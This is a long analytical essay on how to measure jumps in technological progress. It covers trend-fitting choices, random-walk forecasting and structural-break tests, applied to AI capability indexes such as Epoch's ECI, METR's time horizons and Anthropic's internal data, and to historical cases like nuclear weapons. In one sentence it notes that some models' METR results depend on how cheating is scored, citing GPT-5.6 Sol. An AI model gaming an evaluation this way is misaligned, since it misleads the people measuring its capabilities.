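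Now suppose someone finds an obscure model that scored 1,420 in 2014. If the trend starts in 2000, the average rate falls to 30 a year. The 2015 model's gain is now 480, or 16 years of progress, and subtracting the year between the two models leaves a jump of 15 years. If the trend starts in 2010, the rate is only 5 a year, and the jump is 95 years. The jump has grown from 7.5 years to 15 or 95, even though the 2015 model is as good as before and the best performance available in 2014 was slightly better than anyone thought.

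The minor record adds four years of slow progress to the trend, which lowers the rate. It also shortens the time since the last record, so the researcher subtracts one year instead of five. The figure of 95 years relies on a trend with only two points, four years apart, so a researcher should not call that jump robust.

Series with frequent new versions, as in software, are especially prone to this problem. One remedy is to sample the record at fixed intervals. AI Impacts' chess series, for example, uses the rating of the best program at the end of each year. This stops a trivial improvement a few weeks before a major one from restarting the count of elapsed time, but it also makes the date of the major one less precise.

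The choice of window affects the results in real cases too. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports no jump of more than ten years when a single linear trend is fitted to all the records, but jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when several separate linear trends are used. The record had recently been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year, and the rate rose to 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled vehicles. The jumps appear when the jets are compared with the slow period just before them, but not when progress is averaged over the whole history. Grace thinks the changes in the rate of progress are the more basic finding, which seems right, since they are the same in both calculations.

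### Endpoint rates and lines of best fit

AI Impacts calculates the average rate of progress between two records rather than fitting a line to all of them. It considers this a reasonable measure of yearly progress because the researcher has already chosen a shape and a window that suit the data. The method is easy to check by hand, and the line always passes through the last record, so the jump starts from the best performance already achieved.

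This method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on the two endpoints. If the machine of 2000 had scored 1,100, the 15-year jump in the invented series would become 20 years. A least-squares regression, which finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points, uses all the records. For 1,000 in 2000, 1,400 in 2010 and 1,420 in 2014, it gives a rate of about 32 a year. The fitted line reaches 1,900 in mid-2027, so the new model is 12.6 years early.

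Regression is not much steadier with so few points. Changing the first score to 1,100 moves the regression estimate from 12.6 to 17.5 years, nearly as big a shift as with endpoints. The fitted line also gives a score of about 1,465 for 2014, 45 points above the 1,420 that the best machine had reached, so measuring from the line leaves those 45 points out of the jump. Using the regression rate but measuring from the last record gives a jump of 14 years.

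Regression becomes more useful as the number of records grows, but it suits records poorly because they never fall and often come in clusters. The Navy set several between 1859 and 1863, and an ordinary regression would give those few years as much weight as a century with the same number of records. The endpoint rate is a sensible default for short series, with a regression as a check. If the two methods put an advance on opposite sides of the ten-year threshold, the trend is too uncertain for a confident verdict.

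### Missing data and catching up

Discovering the 1,420 model made the jump bigger, but finding lost data can also make a jump smaller. If the obscure 2014 model had scored 1,700, the record would have been rising by 50 a year, and the 2015 model's gain of 200 would equal only four years of progress. The jump would be 3 years, compared with 7.5 when nobody knew about the 2014 model.

This second kind of gap is the main worry with early technologies. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts warns that it could easily be missing records of earlier machines. Its researchers focus their data collection on the period just before an apparent jump. Gaps matter less between two known records that are close in value, because little progress can have happened between them.

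Subtracting the elapsed years also avoids counting progress that only makes up for lost time. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year, then stands still for a hundred years and suddenly rises by 200 units. The gain equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the hundred years that passed leaves a jump of zero. This result means only that the technology is back on its old trend, since people alive at the time would still have seen a huge and sudden improvement. The correction fails if someone sets a minor record during the pause. In the invented series, the old rate of 40 a year would have brought the record to 1,600 by 2015, so part of the final gain was catching up. With the 1,420 model in the series, the method counts much of that catching up as part of the jump.

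Subtraction also doesn't help when the trend was almost flat, because dividing by a rate close to zero turns any real advance into an enormous number of years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the all-time height record. That figure is so large mostly because the record had risen very little since the pyramids. The tower was 54 years ahead when compared with the tallest freestanding structures of its own time, a series with a short but recent upward trend.

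### What a report of a jump should state

To redo the calculation, a reader needs the full list of records with their dates and sources, including minor records and any that the researcher excluded. The reader also needs the shape of the trend, the first year of the window, the reasons for both choices, and whether the researcher used later data to make them. The report should give the rate, how the researcher calculated it, the gain, and the number of years subtracted, so that a reader can see which step produced a surprising result. AI Impacts publishes its spreadsheets and colours the column of growth rates to show where the shape or starting year changes. It also says that its data and analysis probably contain many minor errors, so others need to be able to check them.

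Finally, the report should give the results for other reasonable choices next to the main one. For the invented series, one sentence would be enough: the 2015 model scored 1,900, up from 1,420 in 2014, which is 16 − 1 = 15 years early against a linear trend of 30 a year since 2000, 7.5 years early without the 2014 record, and 95 years early with a trend that starts in 2010.

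## Telling a jump from noise or from faster steady progress

The size of a jump in years depends on the average rate of earlier progress, but not on how regular that progress was. Suppose one record rose by about 50 points every year, while another averaged 50 but rose by 5 points in some years and 200 in others. A gain of 250 points in the next year is a four-year jump in both cases, but it is much more surprising in the first record, because the second had already risen by 200 points in some years. AI Impacts relies on a researcher's judgement that a jump is robust, but with enough data researchers can calculate how surprising a gain was.

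### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is the previous year's value plus a fixed amount, the drift, and a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation s. The same model can describe any measure that rises in a roughly straight line.

Shocks in this model are permanent, so after an unusually good year, progress continues at the old rate from the new level. An ordinary regression on time treats each deviation as temporary, so the next point should be back near the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

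The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead. With m yearly changes, this average equals the endpoint rate that AI Impacts uses. If a technology follows a random walk, the endpoint rate is a good estimate of the drift, and the last record is the right place to measure from.

The forecast has two sources of error. New shocks accumulate, and t years of them have a variance of s²t. The estimate of the drift is also uncertain, with a variance of s²/m, and because the same mistake repeats every year, it contributes s²t²/m after t years. Together these give

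variance of the forecast error = s²(t + t²/m)

The square root of this is the standard error, which shows how far a forecast typically misses.

### Three jumps of the same size

In this table, the record has ten past yearly changes (m = 10) and a drift of 50 points a year. Each row describes a jump equal to exactly four years of progress at that rate, which is 200 points more than expected from the trend.

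| s | Years since last record | Gain | Standard error | Excess in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 250 | 42 | 4.8 |
| 120 | 1 | 250 | 126 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 450 | 110 | 1.8 |

The 250-point gain is far outside normal variation if s is 40, but gains like it happen now and then if s is 120. A jump is also less surprising after a longer wait, as in the last row, where the shocks have had five years to accumulate.

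On a normal curve, an excess of at least 4.8 standard errors has a chance of about one in a million. But the researcher has to estimate s from the same ten changes and may have underestimated it. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution, which allows for this possibility and gives a chance of about one in 2,000 here. For the noisier technology, the chance of a gain at least this large is about 7%.

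### How the model performed on real technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they estimated the drift and s from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

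The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. When Farmer and Lafond added this tendency to the model, the model matched the errors well. Their approximate formula for the corrected model raises the standard error in the last row of the table from 110 to about 143, which reduces the excess from 1.8 standard errors to 1.4.

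Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. On average, s was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in logarithms. Combining this relation with the formula shows that AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is stricter for technologies that improve faster. With ten past changes and one year since the last record, a ten-year jump is about 10 standard errors for a technology improving at 10% a year, 3.5 at 1% a year and only 1.3 at 0.3% a year. The Royal Navy's largest ships grew at roughly 0.3% a year before 1804. The relation is only a rough guide here because it comes from costs rather than ship sizes, but it suggests that some of the Navy's smaller jumps were within normal variation.

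Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme forecast errors were more common than their model implies. Some trends in their data changed, but not enough, or often enough, to make forecasting fail. This counts against the idea that large jumps are a regular part of technological progress. It is weaker evidence about record performance, because many of their figures are yearly averages, which can hide a sudden advance.

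A forecaster could also predict cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Most changes in cost that surprised a forecaster using one approach would therefore also have surprised a forecaster using the other.

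### Testing for a break in the trend

The random-walk calculation compares one gain with the scatter of earlier gains. A structural-break test uses the data on both sides of a date and checks whether one trend can describe them all. It can also separate a jump, which statisticians call a level shift, from a slope change. For a possible break at time T, the researcher fits

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

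where D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c is the size of the jump and d is the change in yearly progress. In the first section's invented series, the machine that scored 150 in 2012 would give a c of 26 points and a d of zero.

The economist Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, applies when the researcher knows the date in advance. It compares how badly the data fit with and without a break:

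F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − p)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, and S₂ is the same sum when a break is allowed. The break adds q coefficients, p is the total number of coefficients, and n is the number of data points. Allowing a break always improves the fit a little, so F has to exceed a threshold that random noise would pass only 5% of the time.

That threshold is too low if the researcher looked at the graph and picked the most promising date. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so searching a thousand dates raises the chance of a false alarm, but by less than a thousand independent tests would. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the threshold should be. His procedure calculates the statistic at every date except those near the ends and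 compares the largest value with the stricter threshold. When only one coefficient may change and the sample is large, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to nearly 9. Data with a trend need different thresholds. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates, with tests for whether each additional break is worth including.

Economists designed these tests for long, regular series, but technology records are usually short and irregular. Researchers often leave out the first and last 15% of the data when they search for a break, but 15% of 17 records is fewer than three points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Each record is also the best of many attempts, so the errors do not behave like independent measurement errors. If progress follows a random walk, a few good years in a row raise the level permanently, and researchers using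 a test that assumes temporary errors can easily mistake those years for a break.

### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It fitted two joined lines to these records, trying 5,000 dates for the join, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

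Epoch's published fit statistics imply an F of about 10 for the change in slope. That is well above the 5% threshold of 4.6 that would apply if Epoch had chosen the date in advance, but the date was found by searching the data, which requires a higher threshold. Epoch instead counted the date as an extra parameter in two standard measures that penalise complicated models, and the two-line model still scored better on both. Epoch also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times and refitted both models each time. The two-line model scored better in 90% of these trials on one measure and about 80% on the other.

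The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The earlier trend also includes a slow period between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when the record rose by only 0.8 points. Epoch did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, and it acknowledges in a post on the index's method that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

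None of the individual releases was a large jump. Applying AI Impacts' method to Epoch's records, with a linear trend that starts at GPT-3.5 in March 2022, puts every later record less than a year ahead of the trend. If the trend starts at GPT-4 instead, the largest jump is 1.8 years, by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. But even that model scored only four points higher than GPT-4o, which is a small gain compared with the uncertainty in the two scores.

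Epoch's model fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. Any jump would instead shift the date of the fitted break. Suppose progress jumped by three points in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and also accelerated from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one 3 / (15.5 − 8.3) = 0.42 years before the jump, in April 2024. A break in April therefore does not rule out the reasoning models as the cause, even though they came out five months later.

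Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this restriction. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks). Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, tested how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. The method guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

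On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast, so there seems to have been both a level shift and a slope change in 2024. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the exact shape remains uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. However, Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models.

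The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated measures would be. It supports an acceleration in that kind of task, but provides much less evidence of one in work that is hard to check.

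### Three doubling times for one trend

The trend in METR's time horizon is similar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have accelerated in 2024. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January and reported doubling times of 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year.

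The three figures cover overlapping periods, and the data since 2019 include everything in the other two. A single slope change around the start of 2024 would produce three different averages, just as two accelerations would, because the longer periods include more of the earlier, slower progress. To find out whether there were two accelerations, a researcher would need to fit separate trends to 2019–2022, 2023 and the period since 2024, or use Bai and Perron's method.

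The figure of 89 days also comes from the shortest period, and a few new models can change it. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, got 100 days from a fit that used only record-setting models and included Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Akimov also reports that METR's own figure for the data since 2023 moved to 123 days, with an interval from 100 to 149. The old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so the move to new tasks and software was enough to make progress look faster.

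In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether progress sped up further in early 2026. For the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend since 2024, but well within the margin of error. For the length of tasks completed 80% of the time, it was on the trend or slightly off it. Later models are harder to place because their results can depend on how METR scores cheating, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

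### Trend breaks in developers' own reports

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the tests the company ran on the model, includes a trend analysis. The analysis splits the company's models at a chosen earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. According to a summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, splitting at Claude Opus 4.5 gave slopes of 15.5 points a year before the split and 28.8 after, a ratio of 1.86. Splitting at Opus 4.6 gave 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

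The ratio more than doubles because Opus 4.6 came immediately before Mythos Preview in the series, so the later line passes through only two points. Its slope is one gain divided by a couple of months. Two points are not enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was a jump or the start of a faster trend. According to the same summary, most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.

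The jump to Mythos Preview was not especially large. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models. That line had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview arrived about five months early. Epoch AI put it around seven months ahead of trend on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above Anthropic's old line. This doesn't show that progress had returned to its earlier path, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and so does not enter the series of record scores.

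METR then examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, its researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

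Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out. If Mythos had been only a jump, later models would have stayed a fixed distance above the old trend line, but the internal models moved further away from it, which points to faster steady progress.

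METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But METR says the index could understate the speed-up if AI takes over more of the research. It therefore considers a wider range than the statistical interval plausible, and would not be surprised by a true ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

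Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

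Surveys are a poor substitute for the missing data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small, coarse staff survey. The benchmark trend is better evidence than either survey, and outsiders could test it properly if Anthropic published the scores and completion dates of its internal models.

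## What the measurements found in historical technologies

How surprising a jump in AI would be depends partly on how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts applied its method to 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to book production, and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Grace concluded that jumps are more common than the team first thought, though still not very common. But the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so these counts can't simply be used as a base rate.

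### How the counts fit together

AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They came from conversations, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for graphs with abrupt rises, and a bounty. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the bounty offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. As of December 2019, the researchers had examined about fifty of the suggestions only partly or not at all. The others do not match the 38 trends one to one, because the researchers often measured a technology in several ways. For example, they followed four different records for the height of structures.

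Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump. There were 88 jumps in total, 49 moderate and 39 large. They came from 63 separate events, because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as three jumps because AI Impacts compared it with all structures, all freestanding structures, and the freestanding structures that existed at the time.

Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust. Fourteen were large and came from ten events, and six were moderate and came from five other events. The remaining 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the trend was too short, noisy or patchy for this to mean much. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of a trend in crossing speed that consisted of two voyages, in 999 and 1492. It counts as three large jumps because it set the speed records for carrying passengers,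 messages and military payloads across the Atlantic, but none of the three jumps is robust.

At an earlier stage of the project, AI Impacts had verified only about five examples and called jumps of more than ten years rare, but a later edition of the results listed 68 jumps, 37 of them large, in 17 trends. The final version still has small inconsistencies. Grace puts the number of trends at 37 in one place and 38 in another, and counts eight jumps in the weight of Navy ships, while the main results page lists six. AI Impacts (2015) repeats the main totals in an edition last updated in March 2021. Grace expected that correcting the remaining errors would add or remove at most three of the ten large, robust events.

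### The ten large, robust jumps

This table lists the ten events. The last column shows each jump recalculated with an exponential trend, using the records and starting years in AI Impacts' spreadsheet.

| Event | Measure | Old record | New record | Jump in years (AI Impacts) | Jump in years (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 13 m | 62.5 m | 8,510 | 8,510 |
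| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | 3,853 tons | 22,990 tons | 416 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 | 203 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 455 knots | 35,400 knots | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 17 km | 42 km | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 | 101 |
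| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 1,850 ft | 3,501 ft | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight (TNT = 1) | 1.85 | 4,500 | 6,802 | 6,802 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 288 knots | 10,000 knots | 524 | 28 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 35 K | 93 K | 140 | 33 |

AI Impacts assumed a linear trend for seven of these ten events. With an exponential trend, the first telegraph and the transatlantic flight are still jumps of more than a hundred years, though the flight only barely, and the other five become moderate jumps. All ten remain more than ten years ahead of their trends, so they still stand out, but the number of large jumps could be anywhere from five to ten, depending on the shape of the trends.

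### Nuclear weapons, telegraphs and superconductors

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. This rose from about 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, or 0.11% a year, and then to about 4,500 in 1945. At the earlier percentage rate, the rise from 1.85 to 4,500 would have taken around 6,800 years, and on a linear trend it would have taken 3.8 million. The choice of trend hardly matters here, because no plausible extension of the record in 1942 would have reached 4,500 by 1945.

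Several things may explain this jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* mentions that a chain reaction involves a threshold, which some people think makes a jump especially plausible. Grace adds that nuclear fission was a recently discovered source of energy and that the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible until a few years before they were used. Governments had never rejected the investment after considering it, and once they took the idea seriously, they were willing to spend a significant fraction of GDP.

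The cost-effectiveness of explosives apparently did not jump. The same page suggests this is because people care a lot about cost, so they look hard for improvements and find many small ones, which leaves less room for a big one. This is plausible, but the nuclear case supports it only weakly because the cost estimates are very uncertain.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge jump in speed for short messages, but possibly no progress at all for long ones. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, ships carried all communication between Europe and North America until 1858, and the fastest took over a week. The first cable needed about 16 hours to send a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that rate, a 140-character message would have averaged 455 knots, compared with 14 for the fastest ship. But Grace calculates that a ship would have been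 faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

The first cable stopped working after about six weeks, and no other was in service until 1866. The second was nearly 80 times faster. Its jump shrinks to 12 years when measured against an exponential trend, because that trend runs from the ships of 1841 to the first cable and is extremely steep. But for most of the eight years between the cables, people were sending messages by ship again. Measured against an exponential trend for ships alone, without the failed cable, the second cable was about 450 years ahead. If the record-holder has broken, a series of records is therefore a poor guide to what people could use.

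Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record rose to 23.2 K by 1973, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, LaBaCuO4, superconducts at around that limit. This discovery won a Nobel Prize, but by AI Impacts' figures it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The large jump came a year later, when a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, raised the record by 58 K. At the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year, that gain would have taken about 141 years, so it came about 140 years early. The record then rose by an average of 5.7 K a year. Someone who understood what the 1986 discovery meant for the theory would have had good reason to expect faster progress before the large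 jump happened.

### Whitney's gin and particle accelerators

The cotton gin shows that a famous invention may stand out little from its trend. AI Impacts' best figures for cotton cleaned per worker per day are 32.5 pounds in 1747, 125 in 1788 and 333 in 1795. The last figure is for an improved version of Whitney's gin, because the researchers did not find the claims about his original machine credible. It is a jump of 23 years ahead of an exponential trend, or 85 years ahead of a linear one, but AI Impacts does not consider the jump robust.

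Grace points out that American cotton production grew as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and that people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. If the earlier figures are right, gins had been improving quickly for decades and Whitney's was another step in that process, though he may still have mattered a great deal to the industry.

AI Impacts found no jump in the performance of particle accelerators on any of the three measures it tried. These were the energy of the particles, the energy available in a collision to create new ones, and the Lorentz factor, which is a particle's total energy divided by the energy of its mass at rest. Progress remained fairly smooth even as physicists moved from cyclotrons to synchrotrons and colliders. A new design does not necessarily cause a jump, since it may start out only slightly better than the mature one it replaces.

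Fast steady progress also makes it hard to get ten years ahead. If a record rises tenfold every seven years, a new machine must beat the trend by a factor of 27 to be ten years ahead of it. In an online discussion of the results, one reader objected to measuring jumps in years for this reason, since most modern technologies improve quickly. The objection is fair if the question is how large an improvement was, but years are still a sensible unit for measuring how much sooner than expected a capability arrived.

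Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis either. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used, and Grace found that it was hardly more effective than the previous drug if patients completed the treatment. Its main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take, which is harder to measure. In telecommunications, AI Impacts found no jump in the capacity of transatlantic cables or in how much information links could carry over a distance. Its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has carried a warning since January 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, though the researchers think the overall conclusion probably stands.

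### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a new kind of vehicle or message has to cover the whole distance before it counts. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, which was the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft needed another 16 years to gain enough range, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. When one first crossed without stopping, those speed gains entered the record all at once.

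Missiles also had to pass a threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. That is more than twenty times the aircraft record AI Impacts used. Anyone who saw that rocket speeds were rising much faster than aircraft speeds might have predicted the jump, even though there was no sign of it in the record for crossing the Atlantic. When a technology has to pass a threshold like this, it helps to track its own progress before it is good enough to set a record.

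Other jumps happened because someone was willing to build something far bigger than usual. The Great Eastern, for example, was an enormous ship that lost money. Grace thinks the Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before Germany built it, since it had little military use beyond frightening Parisians. In such cases the trend mostly reflects what people wanted to pay for, and a jump is weak evidence of a sudden increase in what engineers could do.

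AI Impacts also sorted its trends by the kind of metric. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but far from the whole purpose of the work. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean, is close to that purpose.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps | Trends with a jump | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
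| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were much more common in product features than in anything else. This fits the idea that people find steady improvements in whatever they care about most. But the 73 jumps are far from independent, because many of the trends measure the same objects. Ship sizes and structure heights account for 46 of the 88 jumps in the whole study, and Atlantic crossings account for another 16.

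The absence of large jumps in product performance is suggestive, particularly for Go, where playing strength is the whole purpose of a program. However, six trends is a small sample. Even if 39% of all such trends contained a large jump, a random sample of six would include none about 5% of the time.

Jumps also tended to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check. Part of the connection comes from the method, which can easily count a change in the rate of progress as a jump.

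### Other ways of looking for jumps

Tushman and Anderson (1986), in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments*, studied the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They tracked the daily capacity of the largest kiln, the seat-miles the most capable airliner could fly in a year, and the speed of the fastest minicomputer. They defined a discontinuity as an exceptionally large improvement in the best performance available, and identified eight after the industries began: three in cement, three in airlines (the DC-3, the first jets and the wide-body jets) and two in minicomputers.

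Tushman and Anderson also used forecasts, but of demand for each industry's products, not technical performance. They compared the errors in analysts' published forecasts before and after each discontinuity, and found that these advances generally made an industry harder to predict. This is useful evidence about the consequences of jumps, which AI Impacts mostly did not measure. But eight events in three industries cannot establish how common jumps are, and a large percentage improvement in one year does not necessarily put a technology many years ahead of trend.

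Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, took a broader sample from computer science, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the known methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an advance if it made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them.

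Those shares describe average rates of improvement, and Sherry and Thompson did not set a threshold for a jump. Still, each advance arrives all at once, as a new formula for the number of steps, and the gain depends on the size of the problem. If a method that needs n log₂ n steps replaces one that needs n², it is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. If computers double in speed every two years, that gain equals 13 years of hardware progress for the smaller problem and 31 for the larger one.

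To avoid picking technologies because they looked discontinuous, Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories. Sempere read mostly the Wikipedia article on each and judged, without a numerical threshold, whether it had jumped and whether the jump was small, medium or big. Sempere found 19 technologies with a jump, 13 that might have had one and 18 that probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had big jumps, including aviation, radar and the production of aluminium, though one of the twelve, the transistor, was only a "maybe".

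This sample is better for estimating how common jumps are, but the judgements are much rougher. Sempere acknowledges that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. The transistor, for example, is hard to judge. Sempere's candidate for a jump was the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made it possible to put huge numbers of them on a chip, but it was worse than the existing type for its first few years. In a later discussion, a critic cited data from the economist William Nordhaus showing that computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

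Eight of Sempere's technologies were also in AI Impacts' study, so the two methods can be compared directly. Sempere rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had found jumps in only three, all of them large and robust. If the same proportion held for all twelve of Sempere's big jumps, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have a large, robust jump. Sempere had independently guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' test, or 8% of the 50. Eight technologies are too few to settle on a figure, but they suggest that people reading a technology's history see big jumps about twice as often as the data confirm them.

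### Can the counts give a base rate?

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. It describes its results as "a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar technological trends". The bound is loose because the selection favoured trends that looked abrupt. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* has the same selection problem on a smaller scale, because Sempere had heard about the Great Eastern because it was surprising. However, some trends covered only a short period, so the researchers may also have missed jumps.

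The 32% figure depends on Grace's judgements about which jumps were robust, and some of those judgements could have gone the other way. Grace counted the Pyramid of Djoser's jumps as robust even though the project's notes describe the earlier data as old and sparse. The pyramid accounts for three of the twelve trends with a large, robust jump, so removing it alone would reduce the share from 32% to 24%. Argon flashes, an extremely bright light source from 1943, were about 1,000 years ahead of their trend and 45 times brighter than the previous record, but Grace did not count their jump as robust because the earlier trend was too unclear.

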